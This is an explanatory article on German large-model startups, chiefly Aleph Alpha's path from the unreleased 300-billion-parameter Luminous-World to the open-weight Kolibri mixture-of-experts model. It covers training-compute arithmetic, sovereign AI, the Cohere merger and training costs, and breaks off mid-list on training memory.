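# German large-model startups and the spread of frontier-scale language models outside the United States and China

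## What a 300-billion-parameter model is

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Companies in the United States and China have built most of the largest and most capable ones, but companies and governments in Europe, Asia, Canada and the Gulf have built or commissioned large models too. Germany's best-known attempt came from Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg startup that announced Luminous-World, a 300-billion-parameter model, in 2023 and released Kolibri, a much smaller one, in October 2026.

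Announcements of large models tend to lead with a parameter count, and one European Union programme requires 400 billion parameters. The count measures a model's size, but much of the public argument treats it as a measure of ability. It was always an imperfect measure of ability, and it is a worse one now than in 2022.

### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and they start out random. During training, the program predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an existing text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer stops training after hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, and the final parameters,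 also called weights, are the finished product. At two bytes each, 300 billion parameters take up 600 gigabytes, more than a typical AI chip holds in memory, so even running the model usually takes several chips.

In a dense model, every parameter helps process every token. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020, is a dense model with 175 billion parameters. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, most parameters sit in many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small routing function sends each token through only a few of them. In models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the router typically scores how well each expert suits the token and uses the scores to choose among them, while some shared experts process every token. Training also has to balance the load so that a few experts don't receive too many tokens.

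A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token, and they can be a small fraction of the total. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two models. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active, and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion active. Kolibri has the same kind of design, with 78 billion parameters and about 3.5 billion active, according to engineer Tejas Kumar's *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (2026). This design reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the experts and the computer has to keep them all in memory.

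Developers also differ in whether they release a model's weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V4 or Kolibri, and run it on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because its developer may keep the training data and training code private.

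### How much computing a model takes to train

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do on decimal numbers. A short rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the 6 by counting operations. When a token passes forward through the model, the computer multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust the parameters. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because for each layer the computer has to find how the error depends on both the parameters and the numbers that flowed through them. Two operations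 forward and four backward make six per parameter per token.

Training GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10^23 because the exact parameter count is 174.6 billion. A machine doing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to complete the training.

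The rule leaves out attention, the part of the calculation in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. Brown and colleagues put that at less than 10% of the total for the models they studied. The share grows for models trained on very long texts, so the rule underestimates their total. Tokens count each time the model processes them, so a text used twice in training counts twice. For a mixture of experts, the rule should use active parameters rather than total parameters, as *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) does in its compute accounts.

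### Why 300 billion parameters once meant the top class

In 2022 very few dense models had more than 300 billion parameters, so a developer that announced a model of that size a year later was placing itself in a very small group. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) listed five of the largest: LaMDA (137 billion), GPT-3 (175 billion), Jurassic (178 billion), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion). Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, followed that spring. Its training took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

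Laboratories enlarged their models in this way because Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute increase. They had also concluded that most of any extra compute should go into size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Models therefore grew while the training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens for four of the five on the list. When the number of tokens is fixed, training compute is proportional to parameters. For a few years, then, a dense model's parameter count was a fair indicator of the compute used to train it and a rough indicator of how good it was.

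It did not work for mixture-of-experts models even then. Google's GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters but used far less computing per token than a dense model of that size.

### Why the count is a poorer guide now

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best way to use a given amount of compute. They found that size and data should grow together, so a model with twice the parameters should be trained on twice the tokens. Kaplan's group had earlier reached a different result, partly because it used one fixed schedule for the size of the training steps, whatever the length of the run, and took readings partway through. A shorter run with its own schedule would have done better than those readings suggest, so the comparison was biased towards size over data.

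Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on all but one of the common-sense tests on which the two could be compared. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. That is weak support for an exact formula, but it is enough to show that a model can outperform one four times its size trained with the same compute.

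The rule of thumb from this result is still about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of between one and two for GPT-3 and Gopher. Developers now often deliberately go far above 20, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run for millions of users than a larger one. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

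Two dense models with 300 billion parameters can take very different amounts of compute to train, depending on the number of training tokens. Training on 300 billion tokens, as was usual in 2022, would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on 20 tokens per parameter, or six trillion tokens, would take about 10^25 FLOP. That is about twenty times as much, enough to affect how laws that sort models by training compute would treat the model.

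Mixture-of-experts designs pull size and compute further apart. The table applies the rule to figures from Hoffmann and colleagues and from *DeepSeek-V4*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
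| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

Gopher and V4-Flash have almost exactly the same number of parameters. V4-Flash uses about a twentieth as much compute per token, but DeepSeek trained it on roughly a hundred times as much text, so its training took about five times as much compute as Gopher's. Training a dense model of that size on the same 32 trillion tokens would have taken more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

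Developers can keep training a model after it has gone through its main body of text. DeepSeek took its base model and trained separate specialists from it for mathematics, coding, multi-step tasks and following instructions. Each specialist learned first from selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. DeepSeek then used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others, to reproduce what the specialists do in a single model. None of this needs extra parameters in the final model, and the compute figures in the table leave it out. Developers can also let a finished model write out more reasoning before it answers, which takes more computing but no extra parameters.

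Larger models still have advantages. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash came close to the much larger V4-Pro on reasoning problems when it was allowed to reason for longer. It did worse on factual knowledge, which *DeepSeek-V4* attributes to its smaller number of parameters, and it fell behind on the hardest multi-step tasks. But knowing that a model has 300 billion parameters is not enough to judge how good it is. Its size also can't be compared with that of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because those companies do not publish parameter counts for them. The largest open-weight models, whose counts are public, now have more than two trillion parameters.

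### Frontier-scale models and frontier models

The word "frontier" is ambiguous in the same way. People use it for models with very many parameters, models that took very large amounts of compute to train, and models that do best on tests of ability. In 2022 these were mostly the same models, so people didn't need to distinguish between the three meanings. *DeepSeek-V4* uses the word for ability. It places V4-Pro about three to six months behind "state-of-the-art frontier models" on reasoning tests, although V4-Pro is more than five times the size that Aleph Alpha announced in 2023.

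Here, a frontier-scale model is one with several hundred billion parameters or more, regardless of quality. A frontier model is one of the most capable in the world at a given date. Training compute is a separate measure, given in FLOP. Gopher is still frontier-scale, though it stopped being a frontier model long ago. Chinchilla was a frontier model in 2022 but was never frontier-scale.

### Sovereign AI

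Many of the projects outside the United States and China are called sovereign AI. In its plainest sense, the term means AI that a country or a customer can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines it more loosely as the ability to govern important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, with enough autonomy over data, computing, model adaptation and safety controls. It treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. There is little agreement beyond that. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reviewed the literature and found that the term covers several different projects. The shared term can hide how different their purposes are.

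Some define sovereign AI by who owns or makes the model. *What Is Sovereign AI?*, from the American supplier Oracle, centres on domestic production. But a firm may hold every right to its weights and still lack the chips, network capacity or electricity to run them at scale. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes such formal control from practical control.

Others care most about where data are stored. This is the older idea, which *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces to a 2010 Chinese government white paper on the internet. European "sovereign cloud" services still follow it by keeping data inside the EU. But location alone does not settle who controls the data. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that a government with a legal claim over a data centre does not necessarily control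 it. Control depends on the government's power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

A third group asks who can switch the model off, which depends more on whether its weights are open than on its nationality. No foreign supplier can remotely withdraw a Chinese model that a German ministry has downloaded and runs on its own computers. If the ministry instead rents a closed American model from a data centre in Frankfurt, its data stay in Germany, but the supplier can end the service.

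Suppliers mostly define "sovereign" in a way that suits what they sell. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that few of the smaller companies in this market take the word to mean fully domestic, and that most of their products are built on foreign technology. Aleph Alpha's founder has described what sovereignty means for its customers in other terms, including open-source integration and "maximal transparency".

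## Aleph Alpha, from the planned 300-billion-parameter model to Kolibri

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg on 27 February 2019 to build large AI models in Europe and sell them to companies and public authorities. The startup raised 5.3 million euros in its first funding round and another 23 million in 2021. Earlybird, which led the 2021 round, described the investment as a step towards building the largest AI models in Europe. GPT-3 was then about a year old, and very few groups had trained a model like it.

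### The Luminous models

Aleph Alpha offered its Luminous language models in three sizes: Base, with 13 billion parameters; Extended, with 30 billion; and Supreme, with 70 billion. It trained them on text in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. In a February 2023 performance report, the company put the training text at about 400 billion tokens for Base and 588 billion for Supreme. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Supreme took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly four-fifths as much as GPT-3. That was impressive for a company that had announced less than 30 million euros of funding. But Supreme was the same size as Chinchilla and was trained on less than half as much text.

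For the report, the company tested Supreme on 16 tasks from a public test kit by the research group EleutherAI. The tasks covered factual questions, common-sense reasoning, inference between sentences and reading comprehension. On most of them, the test program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers and counted the most probable as its choice, rather than having it write out an answer. Aleph Alpha compared the average score with those of three models two and a half times the size: OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT, and BLOOM from the international BigScience project. It called its result "competitive". On a wider set of 28 tasks, the larger Luminous models did better than the smaller ones on every type of task, and the company expected a bigger model to do better still.

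Aleph Alpha's press release *Luminous* (2023) went further, declaring Luminous "on par with the world's leading AI language models" and twice as efficient because it had about half as many parameters. The tests showed only that Supreme matched a model from 2020 and two open models of the same size on mostly multiple-choice questions. Those were no longer the leading models. A year earlier, Chinchilla had outperformed a model four times its size, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022, owed its success to following instructions in conversation, which multiple-choice tests barely measure. Aleph Alpha later fine-tuned its models to follow instructions and sold them as "Control" versions. According to The Decoder, a German AI news site, the company had no plans in June 2023 to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT.

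The company's main selling point was transparency. In April 2023 it added a feature called Explain that shows which passages of a source support or contradict an answer. Explain uses a method called AtMan, which reduces the model's attention to one passage at a time and records how much the probability of the answer changes. A sharp fall means the passage was important to the answer. The city of Heidelberg had been using Luminous since October 2022 for Lumi, a chatbot that answers residents' questions from the city's own data and gives a source for each statement.

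### What became of Luminous-World

In February 2023 Aleph Alpha promised Luminous-World, a model with 300 billion parameters for "highly complex and critical use-cases", and expected to release it later that year, after the testing phase then under way. In June the company told The Decoder that the model was in its training and evaluation phase, and the site described it as a possible competitor to GPT-4. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because a model already in testing in February should not have been in training in June unless Aleph Alpha was training several versions or had started again.

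Aleph Alpha appears never to have released Luminous-World, its planned 300-billion-parameter model. The next models it announced, in August 2024, had 7 billion parameters. The company presented them as an advance on its "former Luminous model family" and did not mention Luminous-World. By early 2025 it had marked the technical details of Luminous as "deprecated", as Dingemanse (2025) noted in an article for the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are. The company does not seem to have explained publicly whether it finished training the model, stopped partway or found the result too weak to sell.

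The project was probably difficult because, by 2023, a dense model of 300 billion parameters was going to be either badly undertrained or very expensive. Trained on the same 588 billion tokens as Supreme, it would have had only two tokens per parameter, a tenth of the usual recommendation. Following the recommendation would have taken more than 40 times Supreme's compute.

### The 500-million-dollar round

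In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced a total investment of more than 500 million dollars. The leading investors were Bosch, the Schwarz Group (which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland), and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation with its AI park in Heilbronn. SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the publisher Hubert Burda Media also took part. The sum was very large for a European startup, and it made Aleph Alpha Germany's hope in AI.

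Thomas Knüwer, a German journalist and blogger, called the round a fairy tale in June 2024. In July the company gave details to the start-up magazine Gründerszene:

| Part of the round | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | about 110 million euros | Money in exchange for shares in the company |
| Research funding | about 300 million euros | Money for the subsidiary Aleph Alpha Research |
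| Orders | about 60 million euros | Commitments to buy the company's products |

The total is 470 million euros, or slightly more than 500 million dollars at the time, which is consistent with the headline figure. But less than a quarter of it was investment in the usual sense. The company earns the money from orders only after doing the work. Research funding can pay for training models, but it is tied to research, and Aleph Alpha Research makes its models and code freely available for non-commercial use. Many people kept treating the whole amount as investment of the usual kind, including Dingemanse, who wrote in 2025 that the company had collected half a billion in venture capital.

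The business magazine Capital reported from the company's accounts that revenue in 2023 was below one million euros, against an internal target of six million dollars, and that the company lost 18.9 million euros. The equity alone would have covered almost six years of such losses, but it was too little to match American laboratories that were spending billions.

### The turn to software

In August 2024 Aleph Alpha launched PhariaAI, which it described as an operating system for generative AI. Customers can use the software to build, test and run AI applications in their own data centres or in the cloud. It can also split the work between the two, keeping confidential data in-house and using the cloud at busy times. Customers can choose which language models to run on it, including models from other developers, so Aleph Alpha was now selling software that could run without its own models.

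Andrulis gave the reason in an interview with Bloomberg that September, which Dingemanse quotes: "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model." He added that the investment was not justified. The company's accounts support his view, as does the availability of free alternatives by then. A month before PhariaAI launched, Meta had published the weights of a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, a third more than planned for Luminous-World. After that, a German company that wanted to run a very large model on its own computers no longer needed a German developer to train one.

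Aleph Alpha continued to train some models. Alongside PhariaAI, it released two 7-billion-parameter versions of Pharia-1, one with additional safety training. The company trained them from scratch on seven languages and claimed they matched the latest open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It published the weights and training code for research and education only, and commercial users needed a separate agreement. In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Aleph Alpha presented T-Free, a new model architecture it had developed further with the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's technology division. T-Free does not use the usual fixed vocabulary of tokens, and the company promised more accurate results with much less computing.

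The quiet end of Luminous led Dingemanse to wonder whether it had ever been a working language model, or whether Aleph Alpha had put its name on another provider's model. He has no direct evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the published test results, outside developers' paid access to the models, and the Heidelberg chatbot. He has better grounds for his more practical complaint that he and his colleagues could not find the model to examine it, while Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which relied on developers' disclosures, ranked Luminous near the top until at least May 2024.

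Andrulis no longer runs the company, which Ilhan Scheer and Reto Spörri now head. In the second half of 2025 it began a strategy review. Aleph Alpha, under what it called a "new leadership team", announced that the outcome included cutting about 50 jobs to concentrate on the areas with the best growth prospects. Nothing in the announcement suggested that a new large model was coming.

### How Aleph Alpha built Kolibri

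Kolibri (German for "hummingbird") came out on 3 October 2026, the Day of German Unity. It works in German and English. According to Kumar's summary of the 189-page technical report and the model card, it has 78.1 billion parameters, of which 3.46 billion are active for each token. *I play of the cello* (2026), a study of multilingual models, credits the technical report to 66 people and Aleph Alpha in its reference list.

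The first task was to find enough German text. Most text on the internet is in English, and a model trained on little German tends to write it stiffly and know little about German life. Hartel and Dürr write in *Sauerkraut, Not Burgers*, on the company's blog, that they wanted four trillion German tokens but open datasets offered only 1.94 trillion. They added more than two trillion by building their own system to filter German pages out of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and by including text written by AI models. German made up 21.3% of the pre-training text, according to software engineer Aleinikov (2026) in *Mistral Large 4 vs Kolibri vs Beam*. Pre-training used 20 trillion tokens, so about 4.3 trillion were German, which met the team's goal.

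The developers also needed a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. One made mainly for English chops long German compounds into many pieces, and each piece takes computing time. Kolibri's tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so the developers evidently did not adopt T-Free's idea of doing without one. It averages 4.90 bytes of German per token, compared with 4.35 for GPT-5's, so the same German text takes 11.2% fewer tokens. English takes about 2% more. These figures come from Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026), an AI-written summary of a trade-press article. Its figures for the model's size, memory and chips match Kumar's.

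The model has 50 layers, each with one shared expert and 384 others, of which the router picks six for every token. Those six are 1.6% of the 384, but 4.4% of the whole model is active for each token because the parts outside the experts process every token too. According to Kumar, researchers who look inside such models mostly find experts for patterns such as punctuation or proper names, rather than for subjects such as German law or chemistry.

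Long texts can use a great deal of memory, because the computer has to store intermediate results in each layer for all the earlier tokens that the layer can refer to. Kolibri limits this by letting 40 of its layers refer only to the last 512 tokens. The other ten can refer to the entire text, so storage grows with the length of the document only in those layers. The model can handle 262,144 tokens as standard, or about 1.3 million characters of German, and Aleph Alpha has tested it on texts four times as long.

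Training ran on 768 Nvidia B200 chips at sites in Germany and Finland. Le Fil IA reports three phases: 20 trillion tokens of pre-training, 3.44 trillion of mid-training, and 201 billion of training on very long sequences. The total is about 24 trillion tokens. By the usual rule for estimating compute, training took about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, only twice as much as Luminous-Supreme.

The developers then showed the model examples of good answers and trained it by reinforcement learning on more than 1.2 million tasks of their own. Chatbots that work from a collection of documents often make up an answer when the documents don't contain one. In part of this training, Aleph Alpha used a procedure called Merlin-Arthur to teach Kolibri to decline in such cases, which matters for an authority whose staff have to rely on the answers. Users can also set how much the model reasons before it replies, at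 four levels from none to high.

The finished model takes up about 78 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a single B200 or on Nvidia's slightly older H200. Aleph Alpha published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification, but kept the rights to its training code and methods. With Pharia, it had published the code but forbidden commercial use. Outside researchers therefore have less to help them reproduce the new model than they had with Pharia.

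### How good Kolibri is

In Aleph Alpha's own tests, Kolibri outscores every model of its size that the company compared it with, in both languages. It reached 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is a strong result for a model that runs on one chip. It also reached 96.0% on AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition for school students, but a score that close to the maximum hardly separates one good model from another. It scored 21.4 points higher in English than Kolibri Origin, an earlier model that Aleph Alpha kept in-house, and produced about 2.7 times as much text per chip.

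Its clearest weak point is tool calling, which means issuing correctly formed commands to other software, such as a database or a calendar. Le Fil IA reports that it scored 61.4 on BFCL v4, a test of this skill, while Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a Chinese model from Alibaba with about as many active parameters, scored 70.5. The two models tied at 63.4 on the average of the English tests for multi-step tasks. Such tasks now make up a larger share of AI use, so a lag in tool calling matters more than it would have in 2023.

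"Of its size" also depends on whether size means total parameters or the parameters used for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model, beats Kolibri overall, with 80.2 in English and 79.9 in German. It uses almost eight times as many parameters for each token, so it needs far more arithmetic to write the same answer. But it has about a third of the total parameters and needs about a third of the memory. An organisation with thousands of users, whose chips are busy all day, saves money with Kolibri. A small office with a few users and a cheaper chip may be better off with the Chinese model, unless its origin rules it out. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) similarly concludes that Kolibri is not the strongest open-weight reasoning model, and that the case for it rests on the German language, European law and its efficiency once an organisation runs it across many machines.

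Aleinikov compared Kolibri with two much larger models announced the same week, Mistral Large 4 from France and Beam from the American company Reflection AI. When he wrote, on 12 October, only Kolibri's weights were available. The other two developers had promised to publish theirs by the end of the month.

| | Kolibri | Beam | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 78 billion | 501 billion | about 1.05 trillion |
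| Active parameters | 3.5 billion | 23 billion | 52 billion |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 21.5 | 36.2 | 35.0 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 68.3 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| τ³-bench, banking (customer service with tools) | 38.1 | 38.0 | not given |

The scores come from different testers, so small differences mean little. The gap on expert questions is large enough to be real, though, and it fits DeepSeek's finding that the smaller of its own two models had less factual knowledge. On the banking test, Kolibri equals a model with almost seven times as many active parameters. This is surprising given Kolibri's score on BFCL v4, and it is a reason not to judge a model's use of tools from a single test.

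### How sovereign Kolibri is

Kumar explains that Aleph Alpha means two things by calling Kolibri a sovereign model. First, teams in Germany built it on computers in Germany and Finland, under European and German law and "with no foreign control". Second, customers can run it wherever they like and have less legal work to do, because Aleph Alpha has already done much of it. For example, the company signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and removed personal information from the data before training.

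The second claim is well supported. Because the weights are open and the model runs on one chip, even a small authority can keep the model and all its documents in its own building, where nobody else can switch the model off. But this protection doesn't depend on the developer being German, as is true of any open-weight model.

The claim about how it was made needs more qualification. Kumar reports from the model card that Aleph Alpha used three outside models to prepare the training data:

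- Google's Gemma 4 rephrased English web text. Developers do this to turn messy pages into cleaner and more varied material.
- Mistral-NeMo, which the French company Mistral AI developed together with Nvidia, did the same for German text.
- Alibaba's Qwen3-32B labelled data for the filters that separate good pages from bad ones.

An American model wrote part of Kolibri's training text, and a French-American one wrote another part. Training on such text is a mild form of distillation, and it can pass on a model's habits of expression and its mistakes. The Chinese model's influence is harder to see, because its labels helped determine which pages counted as good and therefore what Kolibri was trained on. Aleph Alpha knew about the danger. It had measured political bias in Chinese open models, and it filtered the training data for such bias. But a filter can only catch bias that its makers thought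 to look for, and a preference for certain pages does not show up in any one sentence.

Using the helper models does not give Google, Mistral or Alibaba any power over the finished model. All three helper models are open-weight, so Aleph Alpha could keep using its copies even if their makers stopped publishing new ones. Its dependence on foreign chips is more serious, because training a successor would again take hundreds of them and Europe has no comparable product of its own. "No foreign control" fairly describes who made the decisions, but it does not mean the model was built without foreign technology.

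A successor matters because Kolibri's knowledge ends on 18 June 2026 and better models will appear within months. Aleph Alpha has not released its training code, so customers who want an updated Kolibri depend on the company to make one, and the company is about to change owners.

### The merger with Cohere

On 24 April 2026, Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, announced plans to combine, with the support of the German government. Under the planned share exchange, Cohere's shareholders would own about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. Given that split and the use of Cohere's name alone, the deal is in substance a Canadian takeover, though the companies call it a combination.

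Press reports value the combined company at about 20 billion dollars. An anonymous source gave the figure to the New York Times in April, and *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) still called it "reported" in September. If the figure is right, Aleph Alpha's tenth of the company is worth about two billion dollars on paper. Aleph Alpha's known sales are too low to account for that price. Its revenue in 2023 was below one million euros, while Cohere's annual recurring revenue reached 240 million dollars in 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). Cohere is more likely paying for German public-sector customers, a research team, and the Schwarz Group as a partner.

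The Schwarz Group's companies committed 500 million euros in what Underside's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce a transatlantic sovereign AI alliance* (2026) describes as structured financing. The term can cover loans as well as shares, so, as with the 2023 round, the total doesn't show how much of the money is equity. The group will also provide computing power through its cloud service, STACKIT, which would make it both an investor in the combined company and a supplier to it. It is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips. ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026) mentions reports that a consortium backed by the Canadian government could invest another three billion dollars.

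Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the final agreement to combine on 16 September 2026. Cohere announced that the combined company would have more than 1,000 employees and two headquarters, in Toronto and Berlin, and would keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Scheer is to become the combined company's chief operating officer. News reports at the time described Aleph Alpha as having moved from developing frontier models to integrating AI software. Aleph Alpha released Kolibri 17 days after the signing.

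In its press release, Cohere (2026) also promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", but the phrase commits it to nothing specific. Safeguards would mean most to German customers if they restricted a later sale of Cohere to an American buyer or guaranteed that work on German models would continue in Germany. Two headquarters and a research centre are weaker protection, since future management can move jobs and budgets. A change of owner would not affect copies of Kolibri that customers have already downloaded. As Aleinikov notes, it can affect support and future versions, but not the right to use weights published under Apache 2.0.

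The deal still needed approval from regulators when the companies signed it. Neither company appears to have announced that approval or the completion of the merger by early December 2026.

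## What it takes to build one

Training a dense model of 300 billion parameters, the size Aleph Alpha planned for Luminous-World, would now take about six months on 768 modern chips and cost roughly 13 million dollars in chip rental. Many European companies could afford that, but a developer also has to pay for experiments before the final run, further training after it, staff, and the chips that run the model for users.

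### Chips for the training run

Training the 300-billion-parameter model on 588 billion tokens, the amount Aleph Alpha used for Luminous-Supreme, would take about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Training it on the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, or six trillion tokens, would take 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

Nvidia's B200, the chip used for Kolibri, can do at most 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common precision for training. Real runs fall well short because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and hardware fails. If each chip reaches 40% of its peak, it does 9 × 10^14 operations per second, or 3.24 × 10^18 per hour. The six-trillion-token run then takes 3.3 million chip-hours, or 181 days on 768 chips. At an assumed price of four dollars per chip-hour, renting the chips costs 13.3 million dollars. Prices depend heavily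 on the length of the contract, and at three to six dollars an hour the run would cost 10 to 20 million. A run on only 588 billion tokens would take 18 days and cost 1.3 million at four dollars an hour.

Meta published enough about training its dense Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, to check the assumption that chips run at 40% of their peak speed. Training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's older H100 chips, which averaged about 35% of their peak. At that rate, the smaller model would need about 3.9 million chip-hours on B200s, so the estimate of 3.3 million is slightly optimistic. Meta's engineers also counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, mostly from faulty hardware. A team without Meta's experience would probably lose more time.

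The B200 did not exist when Aleph Alpha announced Luminous-World in 2023. On the A100, a standard training chip at the time with a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, the six-trillion-token run would have taken 24 million chip-hours, or almost three years on a thousand chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, it would have cost 48 million dollars, more than all the funding Aleph Alpha had announced by February 2023.

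### Checking the estimate against Kolibri

Kolibri's three phases of training on text took about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of what the dense model would need. The main phase, with 20 trillion tokens, used 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40% of peak throughput, 768 B200s would have finished that phase in seven days, but it took 21, according to TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026), an article written by an AI agent. The chips therefore averaged about 13% of their peak throughput.

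Other recent mixture-of-experts models show a similar shortfall. A German consortium trained Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter model, on up to 512 B200s from 24 March to 13 May 2026, as Soofi (2026) reports. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026) gives about 27 trillion training tokens and 3.2 billion active parameters, which implies 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. If all 512 chips ran throughout, they averaged about 10% of their peak throughput. The American company Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, and the model has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Those figures imply 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Arcee's launch announcement described a 33-day run on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, which means they also averaged about 10% of their peak.

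The design of these models explains at least part of the shortfall. The experts sit on different chips, so the computer has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and collect the results. Each expert also receives only a small share of the tokens, so the chips do many small multiplications, although they are fastest at large ones. The estimate also leaves out attention, so the chips did somewhat more work than these percentages suggest. Good engineering can recover much of the loss. DeepSeek's figures for its V3 model of 2024, with 37 billion active parameters, imply about 35% of its chips' 16-bit peak, although it did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format.

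| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Share of peak | B200 chip-hours | Days on 768 chips | Rent at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 300B, 588 billion tokens | 1.06 × 10^24 | 40% (assumed) | 330,000 | 18 | $1.3 million |
| Dense 300B, 6 trillion tokens | 1.08 × 10^25 | 40% (assumed) | 3.3 million | 181 | $13.3 million |
| Kolibri, main phase, as estimated | 4.2 × 10^23 | 40% (assumed) | 130,000 | 7 | $0.5 million |
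| Kolibri, main phase, as reported | 4.2 × 10^23 | 13% | 390,000 | 21 | $1.5 million |

A dense model does not send data between experts, so Meta's result is a better guide to its speed than Kolibri's. If a developer still reached only 13%, the six-trillion-token run would take a year and a half and cost about $40 million.

### Memory

A mixture of experts saves computation but very little memory. For each token, the dense model does about 87 times as much arithmetic as Kolibri but has only about four times as many parameters to store.

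At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the dense model takes up 300 gigabytes. A B200 holds about 180 gigabytes, so two can store the parameters with some room left for users' texts. Kolibri needs only one B200, or two of the older H100s, according to Le Fil IA.

Training takes far more memory than running the finished model. With Adam, the most common method for adjusting parameters, the computer typically stores these values for every parameter:

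- the parameter itself at 16 bits (2 bytes)
- the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment (2 bytes)
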